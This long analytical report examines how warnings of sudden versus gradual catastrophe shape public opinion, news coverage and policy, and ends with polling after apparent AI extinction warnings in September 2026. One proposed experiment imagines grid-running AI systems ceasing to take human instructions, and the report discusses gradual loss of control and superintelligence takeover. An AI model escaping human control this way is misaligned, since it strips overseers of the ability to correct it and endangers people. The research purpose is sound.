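The ranking doesn't separate sudden harms from gradual ones, though warnings of sudden catastrophe may at first seem to have done worse. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which can kill huge numbers of people in a day, did moderately well, while those about inequality, which usually grows over years, did worse. Trippenbach and colleagues think that people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives, which fits the success of messages about jobs and children better than the speed of the harm does.

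They also suggest that people avoid messages about extinction because they dislike thinking about death, and that exponential growth bias makes fast AI progress seem unrealistic. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

The method measures relative preference, so it can't show how persuasive the winning message was or whether the losing one would fail. People may also be poor judges of what would move them to act. Hou and colleagues found that texts about catastrophe can change opinions, and the theme that came last here could still change them. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can affect a whole theme's score. A message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality considerably lowered the mental health average.

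Trippenbach and colleagues state that they wrote the paper to help campaigners mobilise the public. They advise starting with familiar harms and using the resulting pressure to win general rules, such as independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. The message test supports starting with familiar harms, but it does not show whether anger about chatbots and children would lead to rules on advanced AI. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that it might lead only to age limits.

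The Clearer Thinking survey comes closer to comparing a gradual danger with a decisive one, because its list of 16 concerns included both. The gradual danger was "ceding of more and more control to AIs", with people slowly losing their say over decisions. The decisive one was superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people in every field and gains the power to shape civilisation. Ceding control ranked 7th and superintelligence 13th. Misinformation ranked first and the possible suffering of AI systems last.

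The gap between 7th and 13th place is weak evidence of a large difference in concern, because many of the confidence intervals overlapped and people were on average at least "somewhat concerned" about everything except AI suffering. The descriptions also differed in several ways. The survey called superintelligence "hypothetical", while the longer description of ceding control included changes already under way, such as algorithms that choose which videos people watch. Respondents may have worried more about ceding control because it seemed nearer or more likely. The short definition of superintelligence also did not mention a sudden arrival.

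Travis M. ran one randomised comparison. Half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that detail can make a scenario seem more likely, because the survey measured concern rather than likelihood.

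### Dates, gloomy forecasts and support for policy

Campaigners often assume that people will demand action if they learn a danger is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace workers in many occupations, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no date.

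Messages with earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). They also did not increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three dated messages, they found more concern about unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy preferences.

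A press release, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry on its own. The researchers suggest that this date may have seemed more credible than a forecast of imminent upheaval. This is possible, but the result doesn't establish that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. Two messages can have nearly the same effect, yet only one may differ significantly from the control group.

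The dates also had little effect on when participants expected jobs to disappear. Many people may not have believed them. If so, the experiment shows that a forecast of 2026 was unconvincing in early 2024, but not that people would be unmoved by a danger they believed was near. The German climate experiment avoids this problem because its abrupt message did change beliefs about abruptness. The evidence on nearness is also mixed, since in another experiment, published in 2023, people saw greater risks when they read that AI's effects would come soon than when they read that the effects were far off.

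Warnings can affect views on policy without leading to action. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised this share by 6.7 percentage points.

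The warning did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made them less willing, by about 3 points. Stated willingness was also a poor guide to behaviour. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign one of the petitions on Change.org, but only about 3 percent did.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences. An American presidential election and the fall of the German government in the meantime could have influenced the answers. But participants had read the statements unusually carefully, because they had to answer questions about them correctly before continuing. If the effect faded even then, a warning skimmed on a phone is unlikely to have a lasting effect by itself.

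Other findings suggest that support for policy depends on more than fear. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,142 Americans that did not involve AI takeover. Positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation. A master's project at the University of Oxford studied emotional appeals about existential risk with 1,200 Americans. Fear seemed to be a major driver of support for pausing AI development, but the belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for support of regulation. Most of the larger experiments on AI warnings did not report efficacy beliefs like this one.

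### What the experiments varied

One informal poll came close to asking about speed. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how about 500 Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe loss of human power, read one of eleven short texts, and then estimated it again. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by the people who ran the poll, includes "loss of control via speed", which is that events could move too fast for people to manage. They call the poll "small and scrappy" and say they did not analyse it carefully. Even a careful analysis could not isolate the effect of speed without a matching argument about slow change.

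In the table below, "alone" means that the messages differed only in that feature, "mixed" means that the feature varied along with something else, and "no" means that the researchers did not set out to vary it.

| Study | Messages | Severity | Nearness | Likelihood | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines on extinction, present harms or benefits | Mixed | Mixed | No | No |
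| Hou and colleagues | "Doomsday" packet, before and after | Mixed | Mixed | No | Mixed |
| Georgia State researchers | Article on risks or benefits | Mixed | No | No | No |
| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence on danger or progress | Mixed | No | No | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Talk and discussion, before and after | Mixed | No | Mixed | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages on six themes | Mixed | Mixed | No | No |
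| Travis M. | Descriptions of 16 concerns | Mixed | Mixed | No | Mixed |
| Menon and Zhang | Arrival in 2026, 2030 or 2060 | No | Alone | No | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | Optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement | Mixed | No | No | No |
| AI Impacts | Eleven short texts | Mixed | No | No | Mixed |

None of these studies varied abruptness alone. When a reader of the Doomsday packet became gloomier about AI, the cause could have been the speed of the change, the number of possible victims, the ticking clock or all of them together.

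### An experiment that would isolate suddenness

A better experiment would describe one danger and vary its speed, severity and date independently. Suppose the AI systems that run the world's power grids stop taking instructions from people. In the sudden version this takes eight days, and in the gradual version it takes eight years, as one region after another loses control. The texts would also differ in whether thousands of people die or most of humanity does, and in whether people lose the last of their control at the end of 2035 or 2060. The combinations make eight texts, and the researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of them.

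The texts should otherwise be the same. Each would give the same probability, perhaps 5 percent, and say that nobody could regain control afterwards. They would also match in length, characters and number of turning points. The researchers should write versions about several different dangers, so that the result doesn't depend on the power grid example.

The choice of dates could bias the comparison. If both versions began in 2030, most of the harm in the gradual one would come later, and readers might worry less just because it was further away. Bodemer and colleagues' comparison of sudden and slow deaths had the same weakness. Matching the end dates creates the opposite problem, since a gradual loss of control that finishes at the end of 2035 has to start at the end of 2027. One solution is to match the start dates for half the participants and the end dates for the other half. If suddenness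 has the same effect in both halves, the difference in timing is unlikely to explain it.

Two more groups would serve as baselines. One would read about the same danger without learning how fast it would develop, and the other would read a text about AI that contains no warning.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose suddenness changes concern by 0.1 standard deviations, a little less than the effect of the Norwegian text on tipping points. Researchers would need about 3,100 people across the eight texts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent level. They would need four times as many, about 12,500, to detect a difference of the same size between the effect of suddenness in the deadlier story and its effect in the milder one. If only a quarter of that larger sample returned for a later survey, about 3,100 people would still take part. Battiston and colleagues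 recruited almost 12,500 people, so the experiment is feasible.

Participants should first say how fast, how soon and how deadly the danger in the text was, to show that they understood it. Then they should say what they believe about AI in the real world. Both are needed because, as Menon and Zhang's results show, a person can remember a date perfectly and not believe it. Separate questions would cover the speed, likelihood, severity and controllability of AI risks, how confident people are in their answers, and how worried they feel.

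Policy questions should cover both emergency powers to shut systems down and long-term monitoring of many sectors. A sudden story might increase support for emergency powers and a gradual story might increase support for monitoring, a difference that a single question about "regulation" would miss. To measure efficacy beliefs, researchers could ask participants whether each policy would work and whether people like them could help bring it about. They should also offer a real petition and count the signatures.

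About two months later, before mentioning AI, the researchers would ask the same people to name the most important problems facing their country. This would measure salience, which the headline experiments left open. They would then repeat the original questions. They would not have to deceive anyone in the meantime, because every text could carry a clear note that it describes an invented scenario. Fiction labels hardly weakened the effect of Green and Brock's stories.

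The most direct evidence of distortion would be a difference in perceived likelihood between readers of the sudden and gradual versions, since all eight texts give the same probability. A difference in perceived controllability would be harder to judge, because a failure that takes eight days does leave less time to respond than one that takes eight years. If readers of the gradual version were less willing to support precautions than people who had read no warning, this would be evidence that gradual stories can make people complacent.

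## How news media and lawmakers respond to sudden events and slow problems

Most of the experiments so far asked individuals what they thought after reading a text. Editors and politicians decide which dangers the public hears about and which ones governments act on. Researchers can study those decisions through broadcasts, budgets and laws.

### How the Olympics affected disaster relief

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected about 40,000. On the same day, a student wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The main American television networks reported the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of almost the same size. Two days after that storm, the US ambassador declared it a disaster, and its victims received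 American aid.

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) tested whether this was more than a coincidence, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about a tenth of the disasters, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief after 19 percent of them.

Worse disasters attract both more news and more aid, so simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would be misleading. The researchers instead used competing news, which affects how much coverage a disaster gets but has nothing to do with its victims' needs. They measured it by whether the Olympic Games were on and by how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three items, which averaged 16.5 on the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995. An earthquake is no less deadly because it strikes during the Olympics,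 so if its victims receive less help, lost coverage is a likely reason. This is a natural experiment, in which outside events roughly substitute for random assignment.

During the Olympics, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It had to kill three times as many people as a disaster on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

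Across all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points, since the government would help after a huge earthquake and ignore a very small one with or without coverage. The effect was about 70 points for borderline disasters, which made the news only when little else was happening. The 70-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 25 points.

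Big news could also distract officials directly. To check for this, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the third of each year's disasters that had the most competing news. The estimated effect of coverage stayed about the same, though it became much less certain.

### Earthquakes, droughts and food shortages

The networks covered sudden disasters far more often than slow ones. The third column below adjusts for the number of people affected, the country and the date.

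| Disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed for the same chance of coverage as one volcano death | Share that received US relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The figure for food shortages is striking but fragile. In the researchers' model, the chance of coverage rises by about 14 percentage points each time the number of deaths increases tenfold. After adjustment, the gap between volcanoes and food shortages was 64 points, so the ratio is roughly

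10^(64/13.9) ≈ 40,000

The data included only 38 food shortages and are also consistent with a gap of 44 points, which would reduce the ratio to about 1,500. The ratio also extrapolates far beyond the data. It implies that a food shortage would have to kill 3.9 million people to match an eruption that killed 100, but the deadliest disaster in the data killed 1.3 million.

The method may also have missed some coverage of slow disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg counted only stories broadcast from two days before a disaster's recorded date to 40 days after it. That window suits an earthquake, but a drought may not become newsworthy until months after it begins.

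Even if the gap is real, speed may not fully explain it. Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency, wrote that wars and famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes do. The economist Amartya Sen thought the media favoured famines over chronic hunger because famines were more dramatic. Both could be right, because a famine is slow compared with an earthquake but sudden compared with a lifetime of poor nutrition.

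Victims of droughts, which develop slowly, received relief more often than victims of earthquakes, although the networks covered far fewer droughts. The droughts were deadlier on average, so officials may have responded to the greater need.

Governments may have their own reasons to hide a slow disaster. Grossman (2024) argues in *No relief* that leaders of aid-dependent states sometimes avoid asking for help with a drought because the request would make them look incompetent to donors. If so, their reluctance explains some of the difference in aid.

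### When a sudden event changes the law

Political scientists call a crisis a "focusing event" when it draws attention to a problem and can push it up the political agenda. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021), Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in 1997. His potential focusing events are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or reveal a possible future harm, affect a particular place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He called them "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which will have much influence.

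The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which began when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989, is a standard example. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil spills, but in 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

Leaded petrol took much longer to regulate. Public health experts warned about it in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, but the United States began phasing it out only in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. The lead harmed people gradually, so there was never a day when a whole city fell ill.

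Sudden events also help politicians avoid blame. If nobody could have foreseen a disaster, politicians can attribute it to chance instead of their own mistakes.

However, a problem does not have to be sudden to dominate politics. DeLeo and colleagues note that COVID-19 was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and that American officials knew about it before most of the public did. Of the six disease outbreaks or groups of outbreaks since 1995 that they compared, COVID-19 had the largest effect on both the New York Times and the Congressional Record, which contains what members of Congress say on the floor. Members of Congress also discussed emerging diseases more when avian flu cases rose, even though avian flu never infected more than 120 people a year. Steadily worsening statistics can therefore attract attention without a sudden event.

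### When attention produces no law or the wrong one

School shootings get intense attention in the United States but don't often lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such a divisive subject, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem and the remedy. They also cite research suggesting that a single event tends not to lead to reform, which is more likely after several in the same place.

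Even when lawmakers act, they may only give existing programmes more money without asking whether those programmes work. Between March and the third quarter of 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19. They paid for things such as testing, treatment and support for businesses, but none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. This assessment came while the pandemic was still going on, and Congress could have turned to prevention later.

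Voters may encourage this pattern. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes research by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra. They found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although they estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

The same could happen after an AI disaster. If an AI-driven cyberattack blacked out a region, a government could win votes by paying for generators and compensation, but few by spending years checking the software that runs the grid. A sudden event can therefore lead governments to act more urgently without addressing the cause.

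### Why slow crises get too little attention

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, use the term "creeping crisis" for a serious threat that develops over time and shows early signs but is not adequately dealt with by authorities. They start from an older classification of crises by how quickly they begin and end.

| | Ends quickly | Ends slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Begins quickly** | Fast-burning | Long-shadow |
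| **Begins slowly** | Cathartic | Slow-burning, or creeping |

The payments disaster would be a cathartic crisis if the banks fixed their systems for good after nineteen days. Gradual disempowerment would be a creeping crisis.

A creeping crisis gives authorities time to act, but Boin and colleagues argue that authorities often waste it. The early signs look like separate, manageable incidents, and officials who deal with one may relieve public concern while the underlying problem grows. For example, experts had warned for years about organised crime in the Netherlands, but politicians did not make it a priority. In September 2019 a lawyer representing a witness against a gang leader was murdered, and the next day politicians said they were shocked and called for a broad response.

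Similarly, American politicians did not speak about AIDS for years, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Many people had already died of AIDS, but the public heard about Hudson's death all at once. A sudden event can therefore prompt a response to a slow harm, even when the event is a small part of that harm.

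Hindsight biases these examples, because people remember slow threats that became disasters but soon forget those that officials dealt with quietly or that faded away. The examples show that governments can ignore a creeping crisis for years, but not how often they do.

### Sudden changes in policy without a sudden cause

Government policy can also change abruptly even when the underlying problem does not. According to the theory of punctuated equilibrium, developed by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes in bursts.

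Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, looked for this pattern in annual percentage changes to categories of the US budget from 1947 to 2003. An older theory held that officials make small adjustments to last year's policy. It can be written as

policy this year = policy last year + a random adjustment

If each yearly budget change combines many separate influences, none of them dominant, the changes should form a bell curve. The actual budgets had many more tiny changes and many more very large ones than a bell curve would. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports the same mixture of small steps and occasional jumps in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary.

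Jones and Baumgartner attribute the jumps to limited attention. Politicians have more information than they can use, so they may ignore a problem until something makes it stand out. For instance, American policymakers had plenty of signs of trouble at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated them as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

Political procedures can produce jumps too. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare them to the friction that holds the earth's plates in place while pressure builds. Even a gradual increase in pressure can cause an earthquake. Similarly, if the case for changing a law grows by one point a year and parliament acts only when the law is ten points behind, the law stays the same for nine years and changes by ten points in the tenth.

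Baumgartner and colleagues tested this idea in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In each country, change was more uneven at later stages of policymaking, where decisions are harder to reach, than at earlier ones. All the stages dealt with the same social problems, so the problems could not explain the difference.

A law that passes suddenly is therefore poor evidence that the danger arose suddenly, or that a story about sudden danger was persuasive, because pressure for the law may have built up for years. The same caution applies to the political response to AI in autumn 2026.

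### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment on AI policy that tested whether stories get lawmakers' attention. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, and randomly varied the message. Some legislators received a story, such as one about growing competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank.

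The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, registered for a webinar on AI, or attended it. Stories increased engagement by about 30 percent compared with the control message, and expert information worked just as well. Among legislators of both parties, messages about ethics and social effects did as well as messages about the economy and international competition. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage.

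The 30 percent is a relative increase, so its practical importance depends on how many legislators engaged to begin with. If the six versions of the email went to equal groups of about 1,200, and 5 percent of a group normally responded (a figure invented for illustration), a 30 percent increase would mean about 18 more people. A click also takes much less commitment than a vote, and it may have come from an aide rather than the legislator.

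Stories did no better than facts, which matches research on ordinary readers that found stories had no reliable advantage in changing beliefs. However, the experiment did not test sudden-change narratives. A wrongful arrest is sudden for the person arrested, but it is neither a catastrophe nor an abrupt change in AI's progress. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, when AI was less familiar to most legislators.

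### What a count of AI news would have to measure

Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref (2026), in *The guarded engagement loop*, propose that media and institutions can make AI's risks more prominent in people's minds, which affects how they use it. Worried users may tell a chatbot too little and give up after one weak answer, so they get poor results and trust it less. If cautious people stop using AI, the public sees fewer useful applications and risk stories become more dominant. This is a theory for others to test, and it mostly covers concerns about everyday use, such as privacy and safety, rather than AI takeover.

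To find out whether AI news favours sudden catastrophe, researchers would have to classify what a representative sample of articles describes by speed and severity separately, because a single category for "alarming" stories would mix slow catastrophes with sudden but minor failures. Separating reports of actual events from forecasts would also help.

An accurate count of articles could not by itself show that the coverage was out of proportion. Eisensee and Strömberg could compare the coverage of earthquakes and famines with the number of deaths, but there is no death toll for an AI catastrophe that has not happened. If 10 percent of AI articles mentioned extinction, people would still disagree about whether that was too much.

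News could also distort beliefs about speed by covering similar events in clusters. In the disaster data, the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. If editors treat AI failures the same way, one big story could lead them to report several others that they would normally leave out. Readers might then think that failures had suddenly become more common.

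### How unlikely a catastrophe has to be before people can ignore it

The right amount of coverage also depends on how much attention an unlikely disaster deserves. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

A simple calculation leads to the same principle. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. On average, the precaution is worth its cost if

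*p* > *C* / *L*

If the possible loss is a thousand times larger, the probability that justifies the precaution is a thousand times smaller.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay. NASA's management said it aimed to have no more than one catastrophic failure per 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about one in 100.

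Price suggests a much stricter standard for AI that could threaten the whole species. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people works out to 800 deaths on average.

Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger need much stronger evidence than people who want others to take it seriously. He compares this with a hospital emergency room, where doctors examine many patients who turn out to be healthy so that they don't miss a heart attack. He criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and focus on present risks. In later experiments on headlines, Hoes and Gilardi also found little sign that people have to choose between the two concerns.

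The obvious objection is that this standard justifies too many alarms. If a tiny probability is enough, anyone can demand attention for an unlikely danger by claiming it would be terrible enough, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". The standard could also give contradictory advice, since someone could invent an equally terrible disaster caused by the precaution itself.

Price grants that this objection is reasonable and answers that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. He adds that it has little relevance to AI, because experts' estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer for AI if those estimates are reasonable, but it makes much of the argument depend on likelihood again. It also gives no general rule for where to set the threshold, and Price acknowledges that there are leading experts on both sides.

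Coverage that follows his principle is also easy to misread. A danger with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone may belong on the front page, but readers who see it there every week may come to think it is much more likely than that. An editor can make this mistake less likely by printing the probability, or the range of expert estimates, next to the warning.

Under the principle, a slow, irreversible loss of control deserves as much attention as a sudden takeover if it is as likely and as bad. Editors would give it far less if they treated it like a famine and the takeover like an earthquake.

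## Public opinion and policy after the AI warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 a warning about AI spread across the United States in two days. Polls, a White House agreement and an election followed within two months. The episode is evidence of how people respond to warnings outside experiments, but pollsters had no control group of Americans who missed the news.

### From a resignation to the White House

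On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, after only four months. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post drew 142 million views in about a day and a half, according to *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade.

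Members of Congress reacted almost at once. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen asked for mandatory safeguards and testing.

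On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. According to a blog post, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), when a reporter asked President Trump about extinction on 11 September, he said his only concern was failing to "win AI", and he later called such fears a hoax.

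Trump nevertheless met AI executives at the White House on 29 September, and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the title doesn't limit the accord to superhuman machines.

In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. A month later the White House announced deadlines under the accord (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

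### What the warnings said about speed

The warnings focused on how bad a catastrophe would be and how soon it could come, and included little about how abruptly it would happen. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This claim would be equally true whether the collapse took three years or one night. Hubinger also gave a likelihood.

Coxon's phrase "self-improving superintelligence" comes closest to a claim of sudden change because it refers to the mechanism behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, but neither the phrase nor Good's argument specifies a pace. In a BBC interview, Coxon gave a worst case of two years and said that one scenario, in which swarms of AI programs act on their own, could take six months to a year. SmarterArticles presents these figures as answers to a question about his timeline, so they probably describe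 when a disaster could come rather than how long it would last.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for limiting how fast AI's capabilities grow. He wasn't necessarily predicting a break from the trend, since progress can be fast and still follow it.

Some people who read "kill us all" must have pictured it happening in a single day. But the main polls that followed asked about danger, concern and the pace of development, not about how quickly a catastrophe would unfold. The episode therefore shows how Americans responded to alarm about extinction, but we can't use it to separate the effect of suddenness from the effects of everything else in the warnings.

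### How much the answer depends on the question

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, and Politico published the results the next day. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. These groups total 63 percent, which many news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

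The 17 percent who were almost certain were much more pessimistic than Hubinger, although his estimate covered only ten years and the poll question had no time limit. Such certainty is hard to justify on the evidence, so some of these people may hold a distorted belief about the likelihood of extinction. But people sometimes choose the strongest answer to show how alarmed they are, and we can't tell from the poll how many already felt this way in August.

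In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent said somewhat or very likely. The 2026 figure is ten points higher, but the two polls worded their answers differently, so the gap doesn't show how much the warnings changed opinion. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent would probably not have called it "likely" in 2025, but could easily call it a "moderate" risk in 2026 without having changed her mind.

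Two more polls show how large the effect of wording might be. One is from the magazine The Argument, reported in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
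| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | Mid-September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

It is more plausible that these polls measured different things than that belief in an AI catastrophe halved between October and June and then more than doubled by mid-September. The Argument surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, "extinct" is narrower than "destroyed", and people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

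Poll results on policy also depend on the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48 percent said AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over continued development may prefer a slowdown.

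### Questions that pollsters repeated

Polls that repeat a question in the same words give the best evidence of whether opinion changed. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55 percent expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In September, after the warnings, the share was 53 percent, which Quinnipiac described as little changed.

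The large rise therefore came before the warnings, and no further rise followed them. This counts against the idea that the warnings made Americans gloomier about AI in general. But the question is about daily life, and someone can find AI useful at work and still fear that a later system will kill them.

Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43 percent that November and had fallen to 36 percent by late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. It rose again during 2025. AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2024 while concern fell, so concern doesn't simply follow AI's abilities.

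The most recent results in this series show a political split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent. If the warnings caused this change, they persuaded liberals but not conservatives. That is possible, since Trump dismissed the danger and people often take cues from politicians they support. But the rise among liberals happened at some point since 2023, so part of it could easily predate Coxon's post.

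Another YouGov poll, from 18–21 September, suggests that concern about AI has increased recently. Its report, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), shows that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Unease about the pace of AI was also widespread before the September warnings. In May, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a figure of 64 percent from a different poll in late September. The two polls used different methods and wording, so the lower figure isn't evidence that unease fell. On a broader question, 50 percent of people told Pew Research Center (2026) in June 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 52 percent said so a year later.

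A poll already under way on 8 September could have given a much better estimate. Suppose a pollster had asked a fresh random sample of people the same question each day from 4 to 12 September. The samples from the 7th and the 10th would differ mainly in what people had heard in between, so a jump in their answers would probably be due to the news. Even this poll would measure only the combined effect of Coxon, Hubinger and everything else in the news that week.

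### Believing in a danger and ranking it

People can agree that a danger is real without thinking about it much. When politicians decide which subjects could lose them votes, they care about salience, meaning how prominent an issue is in people's minds.

In the poll for The Argument of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 percent of voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. That leaves only about 2 percent of voters who expected extinction and put AI in their top two. They are roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, about the same as the 6 percent among all voters. Expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading political issue.

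A voter can reasonably rank issues by what an election could change. In the September poll that Labow describes, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job. A voter who fears extinction and trusts neither party has little reason to choose between them on that issue. Some people may also say that extinction is "likely" without having thought much about it.

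SmarterArticles offers weaker evidence that AI has low salience, noting that AI was not among the 16 domestic worries listed in a Gallup survey of March 2026. But Gallup chose the list, so AI's absence doesn't show how many people would have named it if they could.

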